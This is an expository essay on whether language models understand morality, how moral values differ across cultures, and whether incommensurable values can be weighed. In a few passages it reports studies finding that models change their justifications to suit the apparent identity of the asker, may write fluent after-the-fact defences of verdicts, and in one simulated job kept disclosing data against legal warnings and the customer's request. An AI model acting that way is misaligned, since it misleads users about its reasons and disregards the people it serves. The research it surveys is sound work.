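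Premise 1 has a different problem. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) consider a program that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions. It would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. The program would have a lot of information about people but might not understand numbers at all.

Someone can give correct moral answers without understanding morality. A man who took every moral question to his wise sister and did what she told him would reach excellent verdicts, but he wouldn't know why they were right, and he would be lost whenever he couldn't reach her. To understand why it is wrong to lie to a friend, he would have to see which facts make it wrong, and so be able to tell when different facts would make it acceptable.

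The example also supports the other side a little, because the difference between the man and his sister shows in their behaviour. She can give reasons, notice a detail he left out, and ignore one that doesn't matter. So a test of behaviour may be able to detect understanding if it covers more than verdicts.

### Prediction without explanation

People can build a program that predicts moral judgements accurately and still be unable to explain those judgements. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tried to predict about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should kill. They used simple formulas and a neural network, which is a more flexible kind of program whose workings are hard to interpret.

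In the fullest of the simple formulas, each side of the road has a value:

*v* = Σ *uᵢlᵢ* + Σ *λₘfₘ*

Here *uᵢ* is the weight that people give to character *i* (a girl, say), and *lᵢ* is 1 if that character is on this side and 0 otherwise. In the same way, *λₘ* is the weight of a moral principle and *fₘ* is 1 if the principle applies. The two principles were that jaywalkers have a weaker claim to be saved, and that the car should preferably not swerve. The probability that someone saves the left side is then

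P(left) = *e*^(*v*left) / (*e*^(*v*left) + *e*^(*v*right))

A formula with the same weight for every character predicted 57.1% of choices. Letting each character have its own weight raised this to 73.2%, and the two principles raised it to 76.3%. The neural network got 77.4%. (Nothing could get close to 100%, because people disagree. If 60 people in 100 save the left side, the best possible guess about each of them is right 60 times.)

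The network's small lead came from particular kinds of dilemma. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally, a cat is crossing legally, and the car must swerve to save the woman. People saved her 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, while the formula predicted 41.1% because it counted both her jaywalking and the need to swerve against saving her.

The network had evidently learned something that the formula lacked, but its output didn't show what. Agrawal and colleagues had to work it out by examining the dilemmas where the two predictions differed most. They concluded that people treat a choice between humans and animals as a special case, in which traffic signals hardly matter. They added this to the formula as a new principle with its own λ. For the woman and the cat, a λ of about 1.6 would raise the prediction from 41% to 78%. With this principle and five similar ones, the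 formula predicted 77.1% of choices, almost as many as the network.

This study is about whether scientists understand people's judgements, so it can't prove that the network doesn't understand morality. It does show that a program can predict a moral judgement before anybody, including its makers, can say what the judgement depends on. The explanation the researchers eventually found, that people put humans before cats, is psychological and doesn't settle whether people are right to do so.

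### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. The man with the wise sister has performance without competence. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) describe the worry behind this distinction as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. The worry is especially relevant to language models because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of moral argument to imitate.

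Most research has measured performance. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical abilities of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a supposedly correct answer. Only 27 assessed the quality of the model's reasoning, and 3 tested whether a model notices that it needs more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict. That is the most serious gap, because a model could pick a verdict first and then write a fluent defence of it, which would not by itself show understanding.

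Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model in most cases by whether it is reasonable, as people judge each other, rather than by whether its answers are correct, since reasonable people disagree about the correct answers. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard suits a society with competing values better than measuring agreement with crowdworkers does, but somebody still has to set the limits of the acceptable range.

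*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies used a simple linear formula to identify, from a model's internal activity, which basic moral concerns a text involved. The models therefore represent moral categories in some way. But the same review mentions models whose judgements of particular cases conflict with the principles they endorse, and models that change their justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. A model can evidently detect that a text is about loyalty without using that information consistently.

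### Hiding what matters

Kilov and colleagues tried to measure competence more directly. They divided moral reasoning into five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what information is missing. Six language models did these tasks for 12 short stories from published research, and 22 members of the public did them for three stories each. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task.

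The published stories contain few irrelevant details. In one, a doctor in a war zone has enough medicine for a child or for an elderly patient, and the reader learns almost nothing else. For a second experiment, the researchers therefore prepared 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, removing morally loaded words and including irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers to do the tasks, and 586 people rated the answers.

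The researchers gave each model a score β for each task, with the public's answers set at zero. The probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to the public's is *e*^β/(1 + *e*^β), so a β of 0.33 means 58%. For picking out relevant features, the scores convert as follows:

| Model | Preferred to the public's answer, published stories | Preferred to the public's answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|
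| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

With the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. With the new stories, the models lost their lead in picking out relevant features. Two models went from ahead to behind, two from ahead to level, and one from level to behind. The differences are moderate, since raters still preferred even Claude's answer about four times in ten. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions in the second experiment. The models were weak at picking out the relevant features, which the published stories had largely identified already.

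It is less clear why the models did worse. The new stories contained irrelevant details, but the published ones may also have been in the models' training data. The raters had changed too, from mostly North American to mostly British. In both experiments the researchers used the best of several human answers to each story but only each model's first answer, so the models were compared with better answers than the public would typically give.

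The philosophers' results are more puzzling, because raters did not find them significantly better than the public at anything. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday stories. Or perhaps lay raters can't recognise good moral reasoning, in which case the models' scores are doubtful as well.

Finding the relevant facts is a large part of applying a policy. Suppose a welfare applicant's bank statements run to 40 pages, and the one important fact is that a large deposit in March was a loan from her brother for a funeral. A model that reasons well about a two-line summary of her case is of little use if it can't find that fact itself.

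### A more favourable result

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the sceptics have overstated their case. Lazar also worked on the survey and on the experiments with the stories. He and Zhu re-examined MoReBench, a test for which philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should meet. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), who present the test in *MoReBench*, write that language models "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them". Strong models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria.

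Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers had listed everything that might matter, while the models had written open-ended analyses, and a good analysis leaves things out. So they gave the models the philosophers' task and had them write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. An automated judge checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' lists. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of them, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%, while their open-ended analyses of the same dilemmas scored between 68% and 72%.

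The philosophers had also broken the test's rules. A criterion was supposed to describe something that most good answers would include, but many were too specific or required several things at once. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reviewer. The rewrite changed 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

These results are good evidence that the original scores were too low. They are weaker evidence of competence, because the list-writing task hardly separates good models from poor ones. Mistral 7B v0.1, a small model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although Mistral's open-ended analyses scored only 54.1%. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. Another possibility is that a long list of standard concerns (who might get hurt, who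 should have a say) will cover most of what anybody writes about any dilemma.

The rewriting raises a similar doubt, because more general criteria are easier for any answer to meet, good or bad. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the models tested, though they gained about as much from the changes as the others did. As Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody has scored human analyses on this test, so nobody knows whether 60% is better or worse than a person would do.

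The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed, more than twice as often as the philosophers raised points that the models had missed. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom and framing, such as suggesting concrete steps or giving a balanced picture of the dilemma. The philosophers raised slightly more points of their own about consequences, harms and benefits than the models did (917 against 878). Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count advice on how to reason as a moral consideration.

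None of this contradicts the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, since the dilemmas in MoReBench are also neatly prepared. Zhu and Lazar say that a model could do well on their task and still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

### Same facts, different words

Researchers can test whether a model judges cases for the right reasons without knowing the right answers. If a model judges a case by its morally relevant facts, rewording the case without changing those facts should not change its judgement. Libert and colleagues ran this test on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in three simulated jobs. In one job, the model answers customers' questions for a financial company, and a customer asks what the company does with personal data. The company prefers the model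 to send a link to its privacy policy, but the customer clearly wants a direct answer. Libert and colleagues regard both responses as defensible, so they checked only whether the model chose consistently.

Researchers worded each case five ways without changing the facts, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times. In one of the jobs, at one level of stakes, how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action differed by 99 percentage points between two wordings. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one comparison.

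Libert and colleagues combine four measures, each with a maximum of 1, into one score:

*C* = (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^(1/4)

*S* is stability when the wording changes. *M* is high if the model's choices move in only one direction as the stakes rise, and *D* is high if its choices don't look random. *P* comes from extra versions of each case, in which everyone affected prefers the same option and the authorities allow it. It equals 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of runs in which the model picks that option, so guessing scores zero.

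Two models fell short of competence in different ways. In the financial job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the information almost every time, so its *D* was 1.0. But it kept disclosing even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its *P* was only 0.43, meaning it picked the agreed option in about 72% of those runs. GPT-5.4 had a perfect *P* in the same job but was erratic whenever both options were defensible. Claude scored 0.81 overall and GPT-5.4 scored 0.41. Good performance in one job was a poor guide to performance in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 in the chemical leak job and 0.21 in the financial job.

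Three cases are too few to rank the models, and later models may do better. The models also weren't compared with people, who aren't fully consistent either. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made different choices in a moral dilemma depending on whether they read about it or acted it out in virtual reality. If every inconsistency ruled out understanding, hardly anyone would understand morality. But a difference of 99 points is much larger than ordinary inconsistency, and in that case the wording practically decided the outcome, rather than the moral facts.

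The models did generally respond to the moral facts. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job had an *M* below 0.9, so the choices nearly always held steady or moved consistently as the stakes rose. Libert and colleagues leave open whether the models have stable policies that the wording obscures or no stable policies. Either way, today's models respond to morally relevant considerations and also, sometimes much more strongly, to irrelevant ones. They therefore do more than predict moral judgements but are still well short of moral competence, which verdicts on a single version of each case could not have shown.

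### Does policy need a machine that understands?

A program that predicts residents' moral judgements could be useful as an opinion gauge without understanding morality, just as a barometer is useful without understanding the weather. But it would have to predict those residents' current views accurately. Talat and colleagues note that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce the views of the population that supplied its data, as they were when the data was collected. Delphi would therefore be a poor gauge of opinion in Amsterdam, however well it predicted the judgements of the American crowdworkers who supplied its data.

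The city would also need to know whom the errors concern. Delphi's average error rate on human rights looks low, but the rate was more than four times as high for descriptions of people's social and economic position, and a welfare policy affects poor people most. An official could find such errors by asking a random sample of residents some of the same questions. This would cost money, which the predictor was meant to save, but the official could keep the sample small and concentrate on the groups that the policy burdens.

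Moral judgements about new kinds of policy are harder to predict. Before Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, few residents probably had a settled opinion about risk scores for welfare applicants. A predictor would have to extrapolate from their opinions on something similar. It might treat the score like a tax audit, which many people accept, or like a neighbour spying through the curtains. The verdict depends on which comparison is better, a moral question that has to be answered with reasons. If the predictor chooses a comparison based on which words tend to occur together, the result may look like public opinion even though the public has never considered the matter.

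Moral opinions also change through argument, as they did about slavery, an example Talat and colleagues give. A perfect predictor of moral judgements could only have repeated the prevailing view while abolitionists were giving people reasons to abandon it.

Reasons also matter to the person a decision affects. Suppose the city investigates a welfare applicant and she asks why. If the city says that a program predicts most people would approve of the investigation, she can dispute only the prediction, but if it says that her deposits exceeded her declared income, she can show that one of them was a loan. Snoswell and colleagues add that giving reasons is a way for people who disagree to show each other respect. Reasons matter for appeals too in some legal systems, where people have a right to challenge automated decisions that affect their rights.

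An official can supply these reasons instead of the program, but they must be the real grounds for the decision. If an official follows a program's verdict and then asks a language model to write the explanation, the applicant may dispute reasons that played no part in the decision. No paper in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues had checked for this, so a city that relies on such explanations is assuming they are accurate.

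In this respect, the simple formula of Agrawal and colleagues is better suited to public use than a fluent language model. The formula has no understanding, but anyone can read its weights. A resident who thinks it is too hard on jaywalkers can point to the weight she wants changed. In that study, choosing the readable formula over the neural network reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, though the loss may be larger for less tidy problems.

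Talat and colleagues compare such tools to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. The people who design the belts and those who require drivers to wear them do the moral reasoning beforehand. Amsterdam's model likewise had no understanding of why wrongful investigations should fall evenly on Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the officials who chose that standard could explain it, and the Participation Council could tell them why it wasn't enough.

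## How much do moral systems differ across cultures?

Moroccans might reject some moral judgments that Delphi learned from Americans and still share the Americans' values. People can condemn different acts because they hold different factual beliefs, live in different circumstances, or care about different things.

Suppose two cities disagree about using a welfare fraud model. If officials in one think that 3% of applications are fraudulent and officials in the other think it is 30%, random checks could settle the matter. If they agree on the figure but one city is nearly bankrupt, they may share every value and still have good reason to choose differently. But if people in one city mind wrongful accusations less, better data or more money won't end the disagreement.

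### A son in mourning

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, retell a classic example from the anthropologist Richard Shweder. Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this violated purity practices connected with "death pollution". In Western countries, a son can do both without anyone thinking he disrespects his father.

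Suppose the family believes that a haircut would harm the dead father's soul. A son who visits the barber would then be abandoning his father when his father most needs help, and most Westerners who shared this belief would condemn him too. Both sides would value duty to parents but disagree about what happens after death. Circumstances could also matter, since the haircut might damage his mother's standing in a village where neighbours judge a family by its mourning, but nobody would notice it in a large city.

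But suppose the family would still object even if they were convinced that the haircut could harm nobody, living or dead. Then they value purity for its own sake, which many Westerners don't. A researcher can't tell these cases apart by asking only whether the haircut is wrong, so she also has to ask whether it would still be wrong if it harmed nobody.

### Seven behaviours in 60 societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) uses anthropologists' field reports to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven behaviours: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

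Curry and colleagues studied 60 societies, including the Maasai, the Highland Scots and the Iroquois, from a sample designed to represent the regions of the world. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reports written about it, and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The researchers found 3,460 relevant paragraphs and recorded whether each described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. In 961 of the 962 resulting observations, the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people who admired open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other paragraphs about them described respect for property as good.

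This is good evidence against the view that a society could approve of just about anything, but weaker evidence that all 60 societies share all seven values. Curry and colleagues found approval in 264 of the 420 combinations of society and behaviour, and no clear evidence either way in the other 156. They found approval of respect for property in 54 societies, of helping family in 47 and of fairness in only 9. They attribute some of the gaps to limited records, because they found more values in societies whose records had more paragraphs. They also defined fairness narrowly, as dividing something to settle or prevent a dispute. An independent coder who included general sharing marked as evidence of fairness 148 paragraphs that Curry and colleagues had not.

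The coding rules also counted the mere phrase "property rights" as approval, which made approval easy to find. The categories were so broad that a society that kept slaves and one that freed them could both count as respecting property. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. The reports are also old (their average publication date is 1961), so a government can't learn from them what Koreans or Kurds think today.

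A policymaker usually needs to know which value comes first, and the study could not measure this. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. They suspect that circumstances explain much of this variation, because family duties are more useful to people who deal mainly with relatives than to people who deal mainly with strangers, but they didn't test the idea. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Both could value family loyalty and respect for property, yet they would probably give a welfare office opposite advice about asking sons for evidence of their fathers' undeclared income.

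Even if every culture approved of fairness, cultures could still disagree about how it ranks against loyalty, or even about what it requires. Another comment, by the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describes an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to split the earnings three to one, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar mix of agreement and difference in international surveys of human flourishing, where social connection matters across countries but the trade-offs depend on context.

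### Three dilemmas in 42 countries

A survey can measure how strongly people favour one option over another, which old field reports can't. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put three dilemmas to 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, at least 200 in each country. In all three, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man acts, and acting kills one person:

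- In Switch, he can divert the boxcar onto a side track where one person is standing. On average across countries, 81% thought he should.
- In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the person on it will stop the boxcar. Here 72% thought he should divert it.
- In Footbridge, he can stop the boxcar only by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path. Only 51% thought he should.

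The order was the same in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues think it reflects basic features of human thinking rather than local norms. But of the roughly 20,000 volunteers who gave demographic information, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college, and young, college-educated people in different countries may agree with each other more than the general populations do. Still, an earlier survey that randomly sampled 1,000 people each in the United States, China and Russia also found the gap between Switch and Loop, so self-selection probably doesn't explain the order.

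Countries rank the dilemmas in the same order but differ widely in how willing people are to sacrifice one person. Americans were much more willing than Chinese or Japanese participants. Because support for pushing in Footbridge averaged 51%, even modest national differences would produce a majority for pushing in some countries and against it in others. A legislator deciding whether to permit an act needs to know its level of support, which can't be inferred from the ranking alone.

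Some of the difference may come from circumstances. Awad and colleagues compared the answers with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a country can form new relationships. Across the 23 countries with data, willingness to sacrifice was higher where mobility was higher (correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge). They suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which does more harm where lost friends are hard to replace. If so, Japanese and American participants may differ less in how they value lives than in what they risk by giving an unpopular answer. A correlation can't establish this, though, and the evidence that endorsing the sacrifice damages trust comes only from Western countries.

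### Where the differences look largest

The World Values Survey covers religion, family, politics and other topics in many countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to place countries on two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation. Countries are spread widely on the resulting map, but their positions reflect more than moral views. The self-expression score depends partly on whether people say they are happy and whether they have signed a petition. Two countries could therefore be far apart because one is richer or freer, even if their people agree about right and wrong.

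Atari and colleagues measured moral concerns more directly. Their questionnaire has 36 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5, about six "moral foundations": care for those who suffer, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. They collected answers from 3,902 people in 19 countries. These are the averages for four of them, with the mean of the six scores in the last column:

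| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 4.18 |
| France | 4.08 | 3.23 | 4.12 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 | 3.71 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 | 3.22 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 2.73 |

The "WEIRD" in the title stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Purity had the strongest link with culture. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its people endorsed purity (a correlation of 0.43, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the other foundations). The samples probably understate the differences, because the participants in every country were "educated enough to complete the surveys online", as the researchers put it in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024).

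Of the 19 countries, Japan came last on five of the six foundations and Egypt came first on five. Egyptians may really care more about nearly everything moral, but the pattern could also arise if Japanese participants avoid the top of any scale. Subtracting each country's mean across the foundations removes a general habit of giving high or low answers. Egypt's raw care score is 1.35 points higher than Japan's, but after the subtraction Japan's is slightly higher, at 0.30 above its mean compared with 0.20 for Egypt. The purity gap between Egypt and New Zealand shrinks from 1.61 points to 0.65. If Egyptians really are more concerned about all six foundations, though, the subtraction also removes a real difference.

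It is also risky to rank the foundations within a country. Equality scores low almost everywhere, but several of its statements say that everyone should have the same income. Someone who would go to prison for equal rights could disagree with all of those. The low score doesn't show that she puts equality below loyalty. (Whether such values can be ranked at all is a further problem.)

### Does the question mean the same thing?

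Researchers call the missing guarantee measurement invariance. A question has it when people with the same level of concern give the same answer on average, whatever their language or society. The usual model of a person's answer is

answer = τ + λ × concern + noise

where τ is a baseline, the answer expected from someone with zero concern, and λ is how strongly the answer depends on the concern. Suppose that people in two towns care equally about purity, with a concern of 2, and λ is 1 in both. In one town τ is 1, so the average answer is 3. In the other, people think it rude to disagree with any praise of virtue, so τ is 2 and the average is 4. A researcher who compared the averages would conclude that the second town cares more about purity, and she would be wrong.

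Invariance comes in degrees. At the weakest level, called configural, the same questions group together in each society. At the metric level, λ is also equal across societies, so researchers can compare how concerns relate to things like age or income. They can compare averages only at the scalar level, where τ is equal too.

Good translation helps people in different cultures understand a question the same way, but can't guarantee it. *The immorality of too much money*, a 2025 study, used the same questionnaire in 20 nations, with professional translations checked by the researchers' bilingual colleagues. Such a check catches wrong words but may miss a correctly translated sentence that people interpret differently. For example, one person might take the statement that the body is a temple with something sacred inside as religious teaching, and another might take it as advice to exercise.

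An earlier version of the questionnaire measured five foundations. Atari and colleagues cite a test of its short form in 27 countries, which concluded that national scores were not comparable. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports a more favourable test in 30 societies, which did find the five foundations. But the strength of the link between questions and foundations (λ) differed between WEIRD societies and others, so the averages were still not comparable.

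The new version is better. Atari and colleagues estimated the share of baselines that differed between countries and treated up to 25% as acceptable. The share was 5.3% for care, 11.4% for proportionality, 16.7% for authority, 21.9% for equality and 24.6% for loyalty, just under the limit. It was 39.5% for purity, so the averages are hardest to compare for the foundation that also shows the largest apparent cultural differences.

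They trace the purity problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, which would leave the gap between Egypt and New Zealand fairly reliable. Their numbers don't fit this explanation well. Six questions in 19 countries give 114 baselines, and 39.5% of those is 45. Argentina and Chile account for 10 of the 45, so the other 35 come from other countries. The gap is probably real, given its size and the role of purity rules in many religions, but the figure of 1.61 is unreliable.

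The same difficulty arises in surveys closer to policy. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* surveyed health professionals in California, urban France and urban China, and found only configural invariance. The wording may have meant different things in each place, some French and Chinese participants may have answered on paper while the Californians answered online, and professionals in some countries may have felt more pressure to give the socially acceptable answer. A health agency that compared the three averages could mistake any of these effects for a difference in compassion. Even a wealthy country can lack a tested instrument. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) note in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* that the MFQ-2 has no validated German version, and they plan to test one on about 1,200 people.

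### Disagreement at home

National averages also hide how much people in the same country disagree. Atari and colleagues give the spread of scores within each country as well as the average, so it is possible to work out how much of the total variation lies between countries:

share between countries = variance of the national averages / (variance of the national averages + average variance within countries)

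With every country weighted equally, differences between countries account for 0.095/(0.095 + 0.876), or about 10%, of the variation in views of equality. For purity, the share is 0.278/(0.278 + 0.656), or about 30%. The rest is variation among people in the same country, though some of that is measurement error. Knowing that a person is French, one can therefore infer a little about her view of purity but very little about her view of equality, the foundation that matters most for welfare policy.

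Across the 19 countries, people on the left cared more about equality and people on the right more about proportionality. Women scored higher than men on equality and purity. On purity, Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45, a range almost as wide as the gap between Egypt and New Zealand. Religion and nationality overlap, though, since many of the Muslims lived in countries such as Egypt and Morocco.

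The phrase "a society's values" may therefore not refer to a single set of values. An official who says that her city values equality might mean that the average resident does, that most residents do, or that the city's laws promote it. If residents are split between favoring equal shares and favoring rewards for effort, the average could describe a compromise that almost nobody holds. Broader groupings, such as the Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, include even more disagreement.

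The same variety makes it hard to replace survey respondents with a language model, because the model has to match the spread of people's scores as well as the national average. New Zealanders averaged 2.61 on equality with a standard deviation of 1.02, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scores above 3.6 and one in six scores below 1.6. A model whose simulated New Zealanders all scored near 2.6 would get the average right but leave out both groups.

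A model would also have to get the connections between values right. In the United Arab Emirates, people who cared more about equality tended to care more about proportionality too (a correlation of 0.47), while in Belgium the two were unrelated (−0.04). A model trained mainly on Western writing might treat them as unrelated everywhere, and so predict that Emiratis who want more equal incomes are no more likely than other Emiratis to favour rewarding hard work, when in fact they are.

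## Can values that share no common measure be weighed against each other?

Someone who cares about both equal incomes and rewards for hard work still has to choose when a tax serves one at the expense of the other. A hospital faces the same problem when it decides how many years of extra life should count as much as one year on the waiting list. People often say that such things "can't be compared", but they can mean four different things:

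1. The two values have no common unit.
2. The two options have no true ranking, not even as equals.
3. The two moral systems have no shared terms or standards.
4. People disagree about what matters more.

A policymaker needs to distinguish disagreement about values from the lack of a common measure for them. A vote can settle what a city does about a disagreement, for example, but it can't create a common measure where none exists.

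### Values without a common unit

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) recommends reserving the word "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit. Two values share a unit if some scale can measure the difference between them, as degrees measure the difference between two temperatures. Without such a scale, nobody can say that the fairness of a progressive tax is three times as valuable as the pleasure of eating blueberry pie. Chang traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers could express the diagonal of a square with sides one unit long. Mathematicians now put the side and the diagonal on a single scale of real numbers, so failing to find a common measure doesn't prove that there isn't one.

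People can often rank options without a common unit. An official may be certain that reopening a burns ward matters more than repainting the town hall, yet have no idea how many times more. Without a common unit, though, she can't do an accurate cost-benefit analysis, which converts every gain and loss into money. Chang gives the example of a government deciding whether the lives saved by new safety equipment justify its cost. If lives and money have no common unit, the calculation gives a precise answer where none exists. Aristotle denied that money could measure every value, but hinted that it might do for practical purposes.

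Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* is a standard source for the idea that basic values are incommensurable, but its main claim is that they are incompatible. Berlin argues that people must choose between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", and that achieving some means sacrificing others. He thinks no single formula could harmonise them all, but he also says that a society has to weigh liberty against equality, justice, happiness, security and public order. Societies force children to go to school, for instance, because they judge ignorance to be worse than the restraint. He doesn't think this weighing can produce certain answers, even among perfectly rational people.

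Disagreeing about how to weigh values is different from having no common measure for them. In the kidney example, one resident might give two points for each year of waiting and another three. The first would choose Ana and the second Ben, but both are measuring waiting and survival on the same scale. Conversely, a doctor deciding alone may still be unable to rank two patients.

A sense of loss isn't good evidence that values are incommensurable either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate. She may miss the chocolate even if she clearly prefers vanilla. Residents may likewise regret losing privacy under a new policy and still be right to think the policy better.

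### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options have no ranking starts with a choice between careers, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A woman could be a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist. The argument runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career would be better if it paid slightly more.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
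4. So the two original careers were not equally good.

The conclusion follows because improving one of two equal things makes it better than the other. If two sticks are equally long and someone lengthens one, it becomes the longer stick. Likewise, if the careers had been exactly equal, a small raise would have made law the better choice. Since it didn't, law is neither better nor worse than music, nor equal to it.

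The argument is valid, so critics have to reject a premise or reinterpret the conclusion. One reply is that the woman doesn't know which career is better. She can't foresee whether she will tire of touring or come to hate contracts, and if she could, she might find that one career was better. Her inability to rank them would then support only the claim that neither seems better, which is weaker than the first premise. This reply is plausible for many policy choices, where officials know little about what will happen. It is less convincing when people know the relevant facts and still can't rank the options. Someone who has heard all of Mozart and seen all of Michelangelo may still be unable to say which was more creative, and it is hard to think of a missing fact that would help her.

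Another reply appeals to vagueness. Some men are borderline bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. "Better than" may also have borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that law is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish this indeterminacy from real incomparability. Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

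The philosopher John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurable options. Suppose a career in music is better than the worst-paid of a series of legal careers with steadily rising salaries, and worse than the best-paid. If there is a zone between these extremes where neither career is better, its upper edge is presumably blurred, so at some salary it is false that music is better and unclear whether law is. Broome then applies his "collapsing principle", that if it is false that one thing is better, but not false that the other is, then the other is better. Law is therefore better at that salary, which means the case wasn't unclear and the edge must be sharp. Broome finds a sharp edge unbelievable, so he rejects the zone and says that it is merely indeterminate which career is better.

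The principle is the weak point in Broome's argument. If music definitely isn't better and law might be, the woman has a reason to choose law, but this doesn't make law better. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have produced many counterexamples. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts the argument and builds a model of value that allows both vagueness and incommensurability.

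Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth way of comparing being "on a par". Her argument starts with a sculptor so bad that he is clearly less creative than Mozart, which means the two can be compared. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that such a small difference between neighbours can't make comparison impossible, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. If neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must be on a par.

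This resembles the argument that losing one hair never makes a man bald, so nobody is ever bald. Chang recognises the resemblance but replies that people handle the cases differently. They can end a dispute about a borderline bald man by stipulating that he counts as bald, and there is nothing more to discover. If they stipulated that Mozart is the more creative, how the two compare would still be a real question. Defenders of vagueness could say that this question feels real only because creativity matters more to people than hair does. The small-improvement argument therefore makes a good case against treating every hard choice as a tie, but it doesn't settle how the options relate if they aren't tied.

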